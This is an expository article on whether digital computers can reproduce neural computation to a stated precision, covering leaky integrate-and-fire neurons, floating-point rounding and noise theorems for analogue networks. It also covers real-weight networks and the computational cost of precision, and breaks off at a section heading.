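# Whether digital machines can simulate neural computation to a given precision

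## What simulating a neural computation to a stated precision means

A neural computation is the process by which a network of connected units turns inputs into outputs, as when a brain recognises a face or a language model chooses the next word. Biological networks compute with voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly over time. A digital computer carries out simple instructions on binary numbers of limited length, moving from one state to the next in separate steps. A digital simulation of a nervous system therefore replaces a continuous process with a stepwise one, and is almost never exact.

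Analogue computers also compute continuously. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes them as encoding values in the magnitudes of physical quantities such as voltages. A program for one is a wiring plan that connects elements for adding, multiplying and integrating over time. Engineers have returned to these machines partly because they may run AI models on less energy, so the problem of simulating a continuous system digitally arises for some AI hardware as well as for living tissue.

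Neuroscientists use digital copies to test ideas about circuits that they cannot fully record. AI researchers also use copies when they rerun a trained network to measure its abilities, or build a more readable version of it to find out how it works. In each case, a conclusion about the original is only as reliable as the match between the original and the copy, and a copy can match well in one respect and badly in another.

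### Neurons and the leaky integrate-and-fire model

A typical neuron collects signals from other cells through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body, and sends the result along a long fibre called the axon. The junction between two neurons is a synapse. The voltage between the inside and the outside of the cell, called the membrane potential, is about −65 millivolts (mV) when no input arrives. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook on neuron models by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, puts the effect of one incoming signal at an excitatory synapse at around 1 mV. Some 20 to 50 such signals have to arrive within a short window to raise the voltage to a critical value, 20 to 30 mV above rest. The voltage then jumps by about 100 mV and falls back within 1 to 2 milliseconds (ms). This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels along the axon without changing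 shape, and at the synapses it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that shifts the voltage of the next cell. Since all the spikes of a given neuron look alike, the information is in their number and timing.

Spike times don't capture all the signals neurons send. Some neurons in the mammalian retina transmit without spikes, using graded signals whose size carries information. Spiking neurons can also use graded signals. *What calcium channels remember* (Kaas, Nerlich and Hallermann, 2023) reviews evidence that voltage changes too small to cause a spike travel several hundred micrometres down the axon and alter how much transmitter the next spike releases. *Analogue signaling of somatodendritic synaptic activity to axon enhances GABA release* (Trigo and Kawaguchi, 2023) found that in young neurons from the rat cerebellum, brief changes of about 10 mV were enough to alter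 release, even when the spike kept the same shape. A digital model that got every spike time right would still miss this effect if it assumed that every spike released the same amount of transmitter.

Much of the research on simulation uses a far simpler object, the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. The textbook's section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it from an electrical circuit. The cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor and lets some of it leak away through a resistance, so an input current I splits into a leak, (u − u_rest)/R, and a charging current, C du/dt. Multiplying through by R gives

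τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest its resting value, R the resistance of the membrane, C its capacitance, and τ = RC the time constant, about 10 ms in a typical neuron. Two rules complete the model:

- Threshold: when u reaches a fixed value ϑ from below, the neuron spikes at that moment.
- Reset: immediately afterwards u takes a lower value u_r, and the equation applies again.

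Under a constant current I₀, the voltage rises towards u_rest + R I₀, slowing as it gets closer. If that value is at or below the threshold, the neuron never spikes. Let D = R I₀ be the strength of the drive and θ = ϑ − u_rest the distance from rest to threshold. If D is above θ and the voltage resets to rest after each spike, the neuron spikes at regular intervals of τ ln(D/(D − θ)). In a network, each spike adds current to the cells that receive it, in an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The LIF neuron has no dendrites, spike shape or graded output, so even an exact solution of its equation describes a cell only approximately.

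### Trained networks

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) summarises the usual design. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token in its input and passes the lists through a chain of layers. Part of each layer, called attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. Another part takes each list separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

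The entries of the matrices are the weights, which are set in training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The intermediate numbers computed in the layers are the activations, which change with the input. At the end the model has a score yᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, write out the whole chain as a composition of such operations. Its last step, the softmax function, gives token i the probability exp(yᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(y) over all tokens. For a small model with 32 layers and 6.7 billion weights, Press estimates about 7 billion multiplications and additions per new token.

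Nothing in this chain happens in continuous time, so a digital rerun of a trained network involves rounding but no time step. The original computation is usually digital too, but a network on an analogue chip has continuous signals.

### Discrete time and discrete numbers

Ulmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equation dx/dt = −λx, which describes steady decay. On an analogue computer, an integrator feeds its output back to its input through a multiplier, and the solution appears as a voltage. The digital program repeatedly calculates the current rate of change, multiplies it by a time step of 0.01, and adds the result to x. With λ = 1 and x starting at 1, it gives 0.3660 after 100 steps. The exact answer is 0.3679, so the error is about half a per cent. Halving the time step roughly halves the error and doubles the number of steps.

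The same recipe, called Euler's method, serves for the LIF neuron:

u(next) = u + (h/τ) × (−(u − u_rest) + R I)

where h is the time step. If the new value is at or above the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Spikes in such a simulation can fall only on the grid of time steps, so even a copy with a perfect voltage may record a spike up to one step late. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama*, locate the main difficulty at the threshold. When the voltage creeps up to it slowly, a tiny error in voltage becomes a large error in the time of the spike.

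Sampling means reading a continuous signal at regular intervals. The readings lose nothing if the signal contains only frequencies below half the reading rate, a result called the sampling theorem. People who work with language models use the word in an unrelated sense, to mean drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 30 per cent, it will produce the less likely token in about three draws out of ten. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token.

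A digital machine also makes the values of numbers discrete. Most scientific and AI software uses floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the significand. The bits in the exponent determine how large or small a number can be, and those in the significand determine how finely the format distinguishes neighbouring values (Carson, 2026, *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*). After each addition or multiplication, the machine rounds the result to a number it can store. The relative error of that operation is at most the unit roundoff, a constant that depends only on the format.

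| Format | Bits | Largest relative rounding error | Approximate range | Peak speed on an Nvidia H100 chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 10^±38 | 1,979 |
| FP16 | 16 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 10^±5 | 1,979 |
| FP32 | 32 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 10^±38 | 989 |
| FP64 | 64 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10^±308 | 67 |

The ranges and speeds come from Carson. The rounding error for BF16 comes from *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (2024), and the other rounding errors come from *Half precision wave simulation* (Gao and Harms, 2023). BF16 uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent than FP16 does, so it can represent much larger numbers. FP16 is eight times more precise but overflows above about 65,500.

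Rounding also makes results depend on the order of operations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number after 1 is 1.0078. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough that the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1. The true sum is 1.0043, so both answers are off by about 0.004. A chip that does many additions in parallel may add the numbers in either order.

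Carson separates these errors from modelling error, the difference between the equations and what they describe, and complains that researchers almost always study the sources of error in isolation. The sizes of the errors need to be compared. In the decay example, the time step causes an error of half a per cent, so FP64 arithmetic has no noticeable benefit, whereas BF16 arithmetic could add an equally large error.

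### Stated precision

A stated precision is a claim with four parts: for every input in a class U, and over a duration T, a quantity Q in the copy differs from the same quantity in the original by at most e. In symbols,

|Q_copy(x, t) − Q_original(x, t)| ≤ e for all x in U and all t from 0 to T.

When chance is involved, one can make the weaker claim that the inequality holds with probability at least p. Anyone who makes this claim must also specify whether the chance comes from a random choice of inputs from U, noise inside the system, or both. The class U covers the starting state and the signals that arrive later. For a language model, T is a number of tokens.

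Theorists often want a machine that can approximate the answer to any prescribed accuracy, given enough time, which is how Ulmann and colleagues describe the modern sense of computing a function. This is stronger than simulation to a stated precision because it covers every e, while a stated precision fixes one e and a single experiment can refute the claim.

Suppose someone claims that a digital copy of a LIF neuron is "accurate to 1 ms". The neuron has a time constant of 10 ms and a threshold 20 mV above rest, and it starts from rest and resets to rest. The copy solves the equation exactly but stores the constant drive D in BF16. At D = 40.1 mV the copy stores 40, which makes each interval between spikes 0.025 ms too long. The first 40 spikes are less than 1 ms late, as claimed, but the 41st is more than 1 ms late, and the 144th, near the end of the first second, is 3.6 ms late. The claim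 therefore can't be judged true or false without a duration T. If Q is the number of spikes in that second, however, the copy is exactly right, because both neurons spike 144 times. At D = 20.05 mV, the original spikes every 60 ms, but the copy stores 20, so its voltage never reaches the threshold and it never spikes. Without a specified set of inputs U, a defender of the claim can always reply that it wasn't meant to cover this kind of input. If the claim said only "accurate", without a tolerance e, there would be no limit to compare the 3.6 ms error with.

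A true version of the claim that a laboratory could test is that, for constant drives between 40 and 60 mV, every spike of the copy in the first 200 ms falls within 1 ms of the corresponding spike in the original. A probabilistic version can cover a wider range of inputs. If the drive is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 60 mV, the copy spikes whenever the original does in about 99.8 per cent of cases, and the failures all occur in a narrow band just above the threshold.

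### What a copy can match

Choosing Q also involves a larger choice about what kind of match to require. The most literal kind requires the simulation to reproduce a single run, with each spike at the same moment or the same tokens in the same order. The difference between the simulation and the original in one run is the strong error. If the system contains randomness, the comparison makes sense only when both receive the same random influences, as when two runs of a language model draw their tokens with the same random numbers. Dou and colleagues argue that a simulation needs this kind of accuracy when it is used to study a pattern of synchrony, or a learning rule that depends on which of two neurons fired first.

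For many purposes, a simulation only needs to reproduce statistics, such as mean firing rates or how often a model gives a certain answer over many draws. The error in these averages is called the weak error, and it can be small even when every individual run is wrong. Dou and colleagues prove separate bounds for the weak error and the error in individual runs, because neither can substitute for the other.

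A copy may also aim only to return the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. A network trained to imitate a detailed neuron model works this way. Matching the original's internal causal steps is more demanding, and even perfect agreement in outputs does not guarantee it. For example, a network with two ReLU units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) returns x for every x. A second network that passes x along unchanged has exactly the same outputs. But switching off the first ReLU unit makes the first network return 0 for every positive x, and the second network has no such unit to switch off. The second network would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know how the first works or how damage would affect it.

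*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference as one between simulation and emulation, terms it takes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal dynamics. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced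 it. In the terms above, the model matches outputs for a class U of questions close to the diary, and the childhood question lies outside U.

A model can be an emulation in this sense without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how well a model's predictions agree with a biological reference, as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure. Their minimum conditions concern what goes into a model. In the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation has to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, run at the timescale of spikes, and use at least point neurons, a class of models without dendrites that includes the LIF neuron. A model could meet all these conditions and still leave out the graded signals that Trigo and Kawaguchi recorded in the axon. It would be an emulation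 at the level of spikes, and researchers would still have to state its error in transmitter release.

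## Whether a digital machine can follow an analogue network: theorems on possibility

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered an argument against thinking machines based on the continuity of the nervous system. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. According to the argument, a machine with discrete states cannot avoid small errors, so it cannot mimic a brain. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but replied that the interrogator in his imitation game may be unable to exploit the difference. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

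In his illustration, Turing replaces the brain with a differential analyser, an early analogue computer for solving equations. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will type. But if asked for the value of π, it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell its answers from those of an analyser that makes small errors.

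The reply aims for a small weak error instead of a small strong error. It works if the digital machine can find suitable probabilities, and if nothing important depends on the digits that the analyser's errors blur. The most serious theoretical case against digital simulation comes from networks that break the second condition. Their answers depend on digits arbitrarily far into a number's expansion, and no program can supply those digits.

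### Networks with exact real weights

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited strip of tape. Given enough time, it can compute anything a laptop can. Some well-defined problems are beyond every Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Theorists compare machines by the languages they can recognise. A language here is a set of strings of zeros and ones, such as all strings with an even number of ones, and a machine recognises it by correctly deciding whether each string belongs to the set.

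Siegelmann and Sontag, in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), studied recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. At each step, unit i takes the value

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

The u are the inputs, and a, b and c are the weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets anything below 0 to 0, and sets anything above 1 to 1. The number of units stays the same however long the input is.

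If all the weights are fractions, such networks have exactly the power of Turing machines. Siegelmann, in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003), reports that 886 units are enough to compute everything a Turing machine can. If even one weight may be any real number, the networks can recognise every language in exponential time, including those that no Turing machine recognises. In polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, they recognise a class known as P/poly. Siegelmann explains this class with an all-knowing adviser who gives a Turing machine extra bits. The number of extra bits may grow polynomially with the input's length, but all inputs of the same length get the same bits.

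The extra power comes from the information a real number can store. Bournez and Pouly (2018) give an example in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*. If the Turing machines are listed in order, there is a real number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can print all the digits of this number. A network with it as a weight could solve the halting problem by reading off the right digit.

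Siegelmann and Sontag store something more general. For each input length n, they take a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answers for strings of that length. Such a circuit always exists, even if no program can find it. They write each circuit as a string of digits:

- 6 opens a layer of gates, and 0 opens a gate.
- The next two digits give the type of gate: 42 for AND, 44 for OR, 22 for NOT.
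- Then comes one digit for each gate in the layer below, 4 if that gate feeds into this one and 2 if it doesn't.

The digits 022242 encode a NOT gate that takes its input from the second of three gates below it. An 8 separates one circuit from the next. The whole infinite string, read as a base-9 fraction, is the special weight.

The network reads the weight by multiplying it by 9. For example, 0.42 in base 9 is about 0.469 in decimal, and nine times this is about 4.222. The whole part, 4, is the first digit. The remainder, about 0.222, is 0.2 in base 9, and the network reads the next digit from it in the same way. Because only even digits occur, there are gaps between the possible values, so the units can find the first digit of a number q without an abrupt test, as 2 × [σ(9q − 1) + σ(9q − 3) + σ(9q − 5) + σ(9q − 7)]. The network extracts one digit every two steps. A part with 16 units counts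 the 8s until it reaches the nth circuit and copies out its digits. Another part, with fewer than 1,000 units and only fractional weights, then computes that circuit's answer.

So the weight holds unlimited information, but the network extracts it slowly, because each digit is one of five symbols and carries only a little over two bits. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) describes an infinite hierarchy of classes between ordinary polynomial-time computation and P/poly. A network's computational power, and so its place in the hierarchy, depends on how much information the digits of its weights contain beyond what a short, fast program could generate.

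The slow reading also leads to a result that favours digital simulation. Siegelmann and Sontag themselves prove that the output up to step T depends only on the first O(T) bits of the weights and of the units' values. In their proof, an error in the units' values grows by at most a factor of LW per step, where L is the number of units and inputs plus one, and W is the largest weight plus one. After T steps the error is at most (LW)^T times the initial rounding error, and the output is correct as long as this stays below a quarter. For a network with 97 units, two input lines and no weight above 1, this requires about 7.6 bits per step, or roughly 7,600 bits for 1,000 steps.

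For any fixed duration, a digital copy with enough digits gives exactly the same answers as the network, but no single program can produce the digits for every duration. Even these networks do not rule out a claim of stated precision, because such a claim applies to a duration T fixed in advance. However, a copy that is good for 1,000 steps may be useless for 2,000 if nobody knows the next digits.

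### What noise leaves of this power

The network needs its digits intact, and noise can corrupt them. Suppose that an error of 0.0001 enters while the network is reading. Each read multiplies the error by 9 along with the digits, so after three reads it is 0.073. The gaps between neighbouring digits are only 0.111 wide, so an error of this size in either direction can make the fourth digit unreadable. Siegelmann and Sontag call their networks weakly robust because small enough changes do not affect the answer. But the largest change the network can tolerate shrinks exponentially as the computation gets longer, while physical noise does not.

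In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, from the late 1990s, Maass and Orponen model a system that has a bounded set of possible states and changes state in discrete steps. After each step, noise shifts the state at random. The system recognises a language if it answers correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ for every string, where ρ is a fixed margin. They prove that any language recognised in this way is regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can check whether a string has an even number of ones, but not whether a string of any length has as many ones as zeros, because that would require counting without limit.

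After the system has read a string, its state is random, and the string affects the rest of the computation only through the probability density of that state, a curve that shows how likely each state is. Noise limits the curve's height and removes any detail finer than a certain width, so a finite collection of curves comes close to every curve that can arise. Strings can therefore be sorted into finitely many groups whose members lead to nearly the same curve. If two strings in a group are followed by the same input, the difference between their curves can't grow, so their probabilities of acceptance differ by less than 2ρ. A string in the language and a string outside it must differ by at least 2ρ, so the two extended strings are either both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton therefore only has to keep track of which group the string so far belongs to.

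A bounded set of states would not be enough without the noise. Casey's 1996 proof of a special case assumed that a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Maass and Orponen point out that this is false, because the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, and so on without end all fit between 0 and 1. Noise rules out such a series by setting a minimum width for each region.

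The noise may be arbitrarily weak, may be correlated between units, and may depend on the state. But Maass and Orponen require it to act at every step and to have a reasonably smooth density over the whole state, so that no part of the system is free of noise. Their theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, where the state is the list of recent spike times, for instance at most 15 spikes per neuron in the last 30 ms.

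The theorem shows that noisy analogue networks can do no more than a finite automaton, which puts them in the same class as real digital machines. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, for example, is a finite automaton with about 137 billion bits, and therefore 2 to the power of 137 billion memory states. Because the theorem covers strings of every length, a digital copy with a fixed, though possibly enormous, amount of memory can reproduce the network's yes-or-no answers however long the input is. The theorem concerns only these answers, and the automaton need not resemble the network inside.

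Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, some network still recognises it without error if the noise never moves a state by more than a small enough amount. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because large shifts are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0, which a finite automaton with three states can recognise.

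This is because such a network cannot store one bit indefinitely. At each step, whatever its current state, there is at least a small probability c that it in effect restarts from a state drawn from one fixed distribution, which erases all trace of earlier input. If two copies of the network read different first symbols and then the same r symbols, their probabilities of answering yes differ by at most (1 − c)^r. Once this bound falls below twice the margin, the network can't reliably give different answers. With c = 0.01 and a network meant to be right three times out of four, this happens after 69 symbols. For long strings only the last r symbols can matter, so a network can recognise "ends with 0" but not "begins with 0".

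How soon the theorem guarantees forgetting depends on c, which can be extremely small in a large network. If each of 100 units, with independent noise, has a 50 per cent chance of a fresh draw, the chance that all of them restart together is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem then guarantees forgetting only after about 10³⁰ steps, although a given network may forget far sooner. The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length. It also applies to a computer's memory chips, whose voltages fluctuate, yet they hold a bit long enough for any practical purpose.

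Noise is less of a problem for feedforward networks, in which signals pass through a fixed number of layers without feedback. Maass and Sontag convert any such network of on-off gates into a noisy analogue network with the same number of gates, whose output is arbitrarily close to the original's with probability arbitrarily near 1. They multiply all the weights and thresholds by a large factor, so that the signals are much larger than the noise. Each gate then has a tiny chance of failing, and because the number of gates is fixed, the total chance of failure stays small. In a recurrent network, every further step adds another chance of failure.

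### Whether brains escape the theorems

In 2005 the philosopher Whit Schonbein used these results to answer philosophers who had suggested that cognition, being continuous, might exceed the power of any conventional computer. He argued that noise reduces analogue networks to the power of conventional automata, and that noise pervades biological information processing. Anyone who thinks that brains use the extra power has to explain how they could do so despite the noise.

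Siegelmann defends her model by comparing its real weights to the constants of physics. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, even though nobody can measure those values exactly, and a network's behaviour may likewise depend on weights that nobody can write down. She adds that exact real numbers are a normal idealisation in mathematics, and that a network never needs infinitely many digits at once, because only the first O(T) bits affect the first T steps. A learning system could even acquire the digits as it runs, fixing the qth digit of a weight in time for the qth step.

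The comparison with the planets supports the view that exact constants may exist, but it doesn't show that a physical network could use their digits far past the decimal point, which is what the noise theorems are about. Siegelmann also concedes that, over a finite time, replacing the constants with fractions can give similar qualitative behaviour. A simulation of stated duration can use fractions, provided they are close enough to the constants to give the stated accuracy.

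Siegelmann's paper does describe one way in which chance adds power. A network with fractional weights is given a coin that lands heads with probability p, a real number that no program can compute. The network can estimate p by counting heads over many tosses. A million tosses fix p to about one part in a thousand, or ten binary digits, and the digits of p can carry information that no Turing machine could produce. This places the network's power between ordinary probabilistic computation and P/poly. But every other part of the network has to work perfectly. Siegelmann accepts that with a richer, continuous kind of noise the power may drop to that of finite automata or below. Real neurons have fluctuating voltages and unreliable synapses throughout, so they are much closer to the model of Maass and Orponen than to a perfect machine with one random coin.

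### Shannon's analogue computer

The theorems so far assume that a network moves in discrete steps, while neurons and analogue chips work in continuous time. The standard theory for continuous time grew out of the differential analyser, the machine in Turing's example. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised version with the same kinds of element, the general purpose analog computer (GPAC). Olivier Bournez reviews the theory in his part of the 2026 survey by Ulmann and colleagues. A GPAC can produce exactly the signals that solve equations of the form y′ = p(y), where p is a list of polynomials. For example, two units with y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁ produce a sine and a cosine.

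Shannon's original definition required the GPAC to produce the value f(t) at time t. This excluded some ordinary functions, such as the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. Under the modern definition, the GPAC receives its input as a starting value, and its output may converge gradually to the answer. The GPAC then computes the same real functions as a Turing machine on any bounded interval with computable end points.

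In one direction, a digital machine solves the polynomial equations step by step and keeps its error as small as required. The other direction is more surprising, since a smooth flow has to carry out the separate steps of a digital program. In the usual construction, which Bournez and Pouly explain, the digits of a number hold the contents of the tape, and arithmetic on the number reads, writes and moves along the tape. If the digits are 0 and 2 in base 4, a number that starts with 0 is at most 1/6 and a number that starts with 2 is at least 1/2, so a rough comparison can tell them apart. To run the steps in order, the equations contain a clock and two copies of the state. In the first half of each time unit, one copy moves to its new value while the other stays still. In the second half, the other copy catches up. A rounding function corrects errors of up to a quarter at each stage.

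Bournez and his co-authors conclude that the power beyond Turing machines is an artefact of unlimited precision and noise-free constants, and disappears if the computation has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances. There is a short argument for this in the case of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. If a network's answers stay the same whenever every weight shifts by less than some fixed amount, one can replace each weight with a nearby fraction without changing any answer, and a Turing machine can do anything that a network with fractional weights can do.

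A robust analogue machine thus has the power of a Turing machine, whereas Maass and Orponen allow only that of a finite automaton. The results differ because Maass and Orponen fix the noise level first and then require correct answers on strings of every length, while Bournez's machines can become more precise as the problem grows. In Bournez's theory, precision plays the role of memory in a Turing machine, and a tape with n cells requires a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A real device has a fixed precision, so Maass and Orponen's result applies to it.

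Polynomial equations can express the smooth exponential curves in detailed models of a neuron's membrane, but not the reset of the LIF neuron, which is a sudden jump. Systems that mix smooth change with jumps can, in theory, make infinitely many jumps in a finite time. Bournez and Pouly list this among the standard ways to construct imaginary machines more powerful than Turing's. A neuron can't do this because it needs a short recovery period after each spike.

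Noise-free analogue machines also share a limit with digital ones. Because a smooth flow can imitate any program, no general method can answer some questions about its behaviour over unlimited time, such as whether it will ever reach a certain region or settle into a cycle. A digital copy can still follow the flow for an hour to any accuracy.

### Uncomputable solutions and uncomputable training

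Two further results seem to count against digital simulation. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a case of the wave equation, which describes sound and light, where a program can compute the starting state to any desired accuracy but not the later one. This can happen because waves can focus. If a spherical disturbance f(r) starts from rest and travels at speed 1, its value at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1), which depends on a slope. Suppose f is a sum of ripples, one for each program that halts. The ripple for program k has a slope of 4⁻ᵏ at r = 1, but it is extremely low if the program takes long to halt. A computer can find the height of f to any desired accuracy by running the programs for long enough, because those still running can add only negligible height. But the slope at r = 1 is the sum of 4⁻ᵏ over all the programs that halt, and computing it to any desired accuracy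 would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The wave's height at the centre at time 1 depends on this slope, so it can't be computed to any desired accuracy either.

This result concerns running a continuous system, so it bears on simulation in principle. But voltage in a neuron's branches spreads by a kind of diffusion, which smooths out ripples instead of focusing them. The example also needs infinitely fine detail in the starting state, and Ulmann and colleagues class it with exact real weights as an unphysical idealisation. It still matters in practice for stated precision, because a tight limit on errors in the starting values may not keep the outcome accurate if the outcome depends on the slopes of those values.

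The other result concerns optimisation, the search for the settings that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, show that for many such problems no Turing machine can find the best settings, or even come within a fixed distance of them, for all inputs. For example, suppose the task is to choose x between −1 and 1 to make ax as large as possible, given a number a. The answer is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. A program that receives the digits of a one by one and has seen only zeros can't tell which sign a has, yet any answer that is off by less than 1 would reveal it. The best value of ax is easy to compute, though, because it is the size of a. Lee and colleagues prove their general theorem by building inputs that stay at a dividing point, like a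 = 0 here, unless a certain program halts, so any method for finding the best settings would solve the halting problem.

One of their examples is a small ReLU network with three inputs, three hidden units and at least 14 training examples. No program can return weights within a distance of 4 from a best set for every possible set of training data. They note that the theorem is about the weights and does not rule out approximating the network as a function. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) shows that a program can compute the best setting if there is exactly one, but that if there are several, some or all of them may be uncomputable. Neural networks nearly always have several best sets of weights, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the function.

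These results apply only to an idealised form of training. Lee and colleagues trace them to the use of arbitrary real numbers as data, while actual training data have a finite number of digits and engineers do not look for the exact optimum. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) reviews cases in which a network that performs the task exists and a computer could run it, but no algorithm can learn it from the data. Running a network with computable weights takes a finite number of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, and a digital machine can do all of these to any accuracy.

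Some researchers see these results as a reason to build analogue hardware. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) compares digital and analogue computing on inverse problems, in which the original signal must be recovered from a set of measurements. It finds that Turing machines can't give the guarantees that trustworthy AI would need, whereas Blum–Shub–Smale machines could under fairly general conditions. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine stores real numbers exactly and tests whether two of them are equal. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical model of analogue computing is generally accepted. Bournez and Pouly say that theorists usually treat the Blum–Shub–Smale model as a mathematical tool rather than a realistic picture of analogue machines. Its advantage over digital computers depends on exact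 real numbers, which noise prevents any physical device from representing.

The jump that defeats optimisation also occurs in running a network, wherever a continuous quantity decides between discrete outcomes. If the constant drive of an LIF neuron is exactly at the threshold, a program that reads its digits one by one can never determine whether the neuron should spike. The same is true of greedy decoding when two tokens have exactly equal scores. No program can therefore get every spike or every token right for all real-valued inputs, however many digits it uses. Extra digits would narrow the band of drives in which the BF16 copy of the LIF neuron went wrong, but would not eliminate it.

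## How the cost grows with precision and duration: theorems on computing time

A digital copy can reach any stated precision, except for inputs exactly on a threshold, but this result does not establish how long the computation takes. Computing time depends on how many digits the user wants and how long a period of activity the copy must simulate.

### Computing a signal to n digits

A program computes a function f to n binary digits if, for every input t, it returns a number within 2⁻ⁿ of f(t). It may ask for as many digits of t as it needs. Polynomial time here means polynomial in n. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) gives sine as an example of a function computable in polynomial time. For t between 0 and 1, the terms of the series t − t³/3! + t⁵/5! − … shrink so fast that 9 of them give 53 binary digits, the precision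 of FP64, and 84 give 1,000.

Euler's method is much slower. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps, so solving the earlier decay equation to 53 binary digits would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 19 days at a billion steps per second. But it needs very little memory, because it stores only the current value and the time.

In a wide range of differential equations, the rate of change of h is a function g(t, h) that is Lipschitz and that a program can compute in polynomial time. Lipschitz means that, at any given time, the rates of change for two values of h differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between those values. In 1983 Ker-I Ko pointed out that Euler's method solves such equations in polynomial space. The memory it uses grows no faster than a power of n, the number of digits of precision, although the time may grow exponentially. Problems solvable in polynomial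 space form the class PSPACE, which contains all the problems solvable in polynomial time and, most theorists believe, many others.

Kawamura proved that some equations of this kind are as hard as anything in PSPACE. The proof stores the memory of a digital machine in the digits of h, and the equation moves h from one memory state to the next. The Lipschitz condition prevents nearby solutions from separating quickly, so each digit of h can affect only digits much further to the right. Kawamura showed that a machine restricted in this way can still solve every problem in PSPACE. The final equation divides the interval from 0 to 1 into infinitely many pieces, one for each possible question, and h is positive at the middle of a piece exactly when the answer is yes. The positive values are extremely small, so h must be computed to many digits to read an answer.

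The function g in this proof contains ever finer detail, unlike the equations in ordinary models of neurons. The prospects are better for polynomial differential equations, the kind that a general purpose analog computer solves. In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) prove that a function is computable in polynomial time exactly when some polynomial differential equation computes it along a solution curve of polynomial length. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the theorem counts length instead of duration because rescaling time can speed up an equation but doesn't change the distance its solution travels. Two units that produce a sine and a cosine move around a circle at constant speed, so over 50 time units they trace a curve of length 50. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every time unit travels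 about 10¹⁵ in the same time.

### An input that makes a LIF neuron hard to compute

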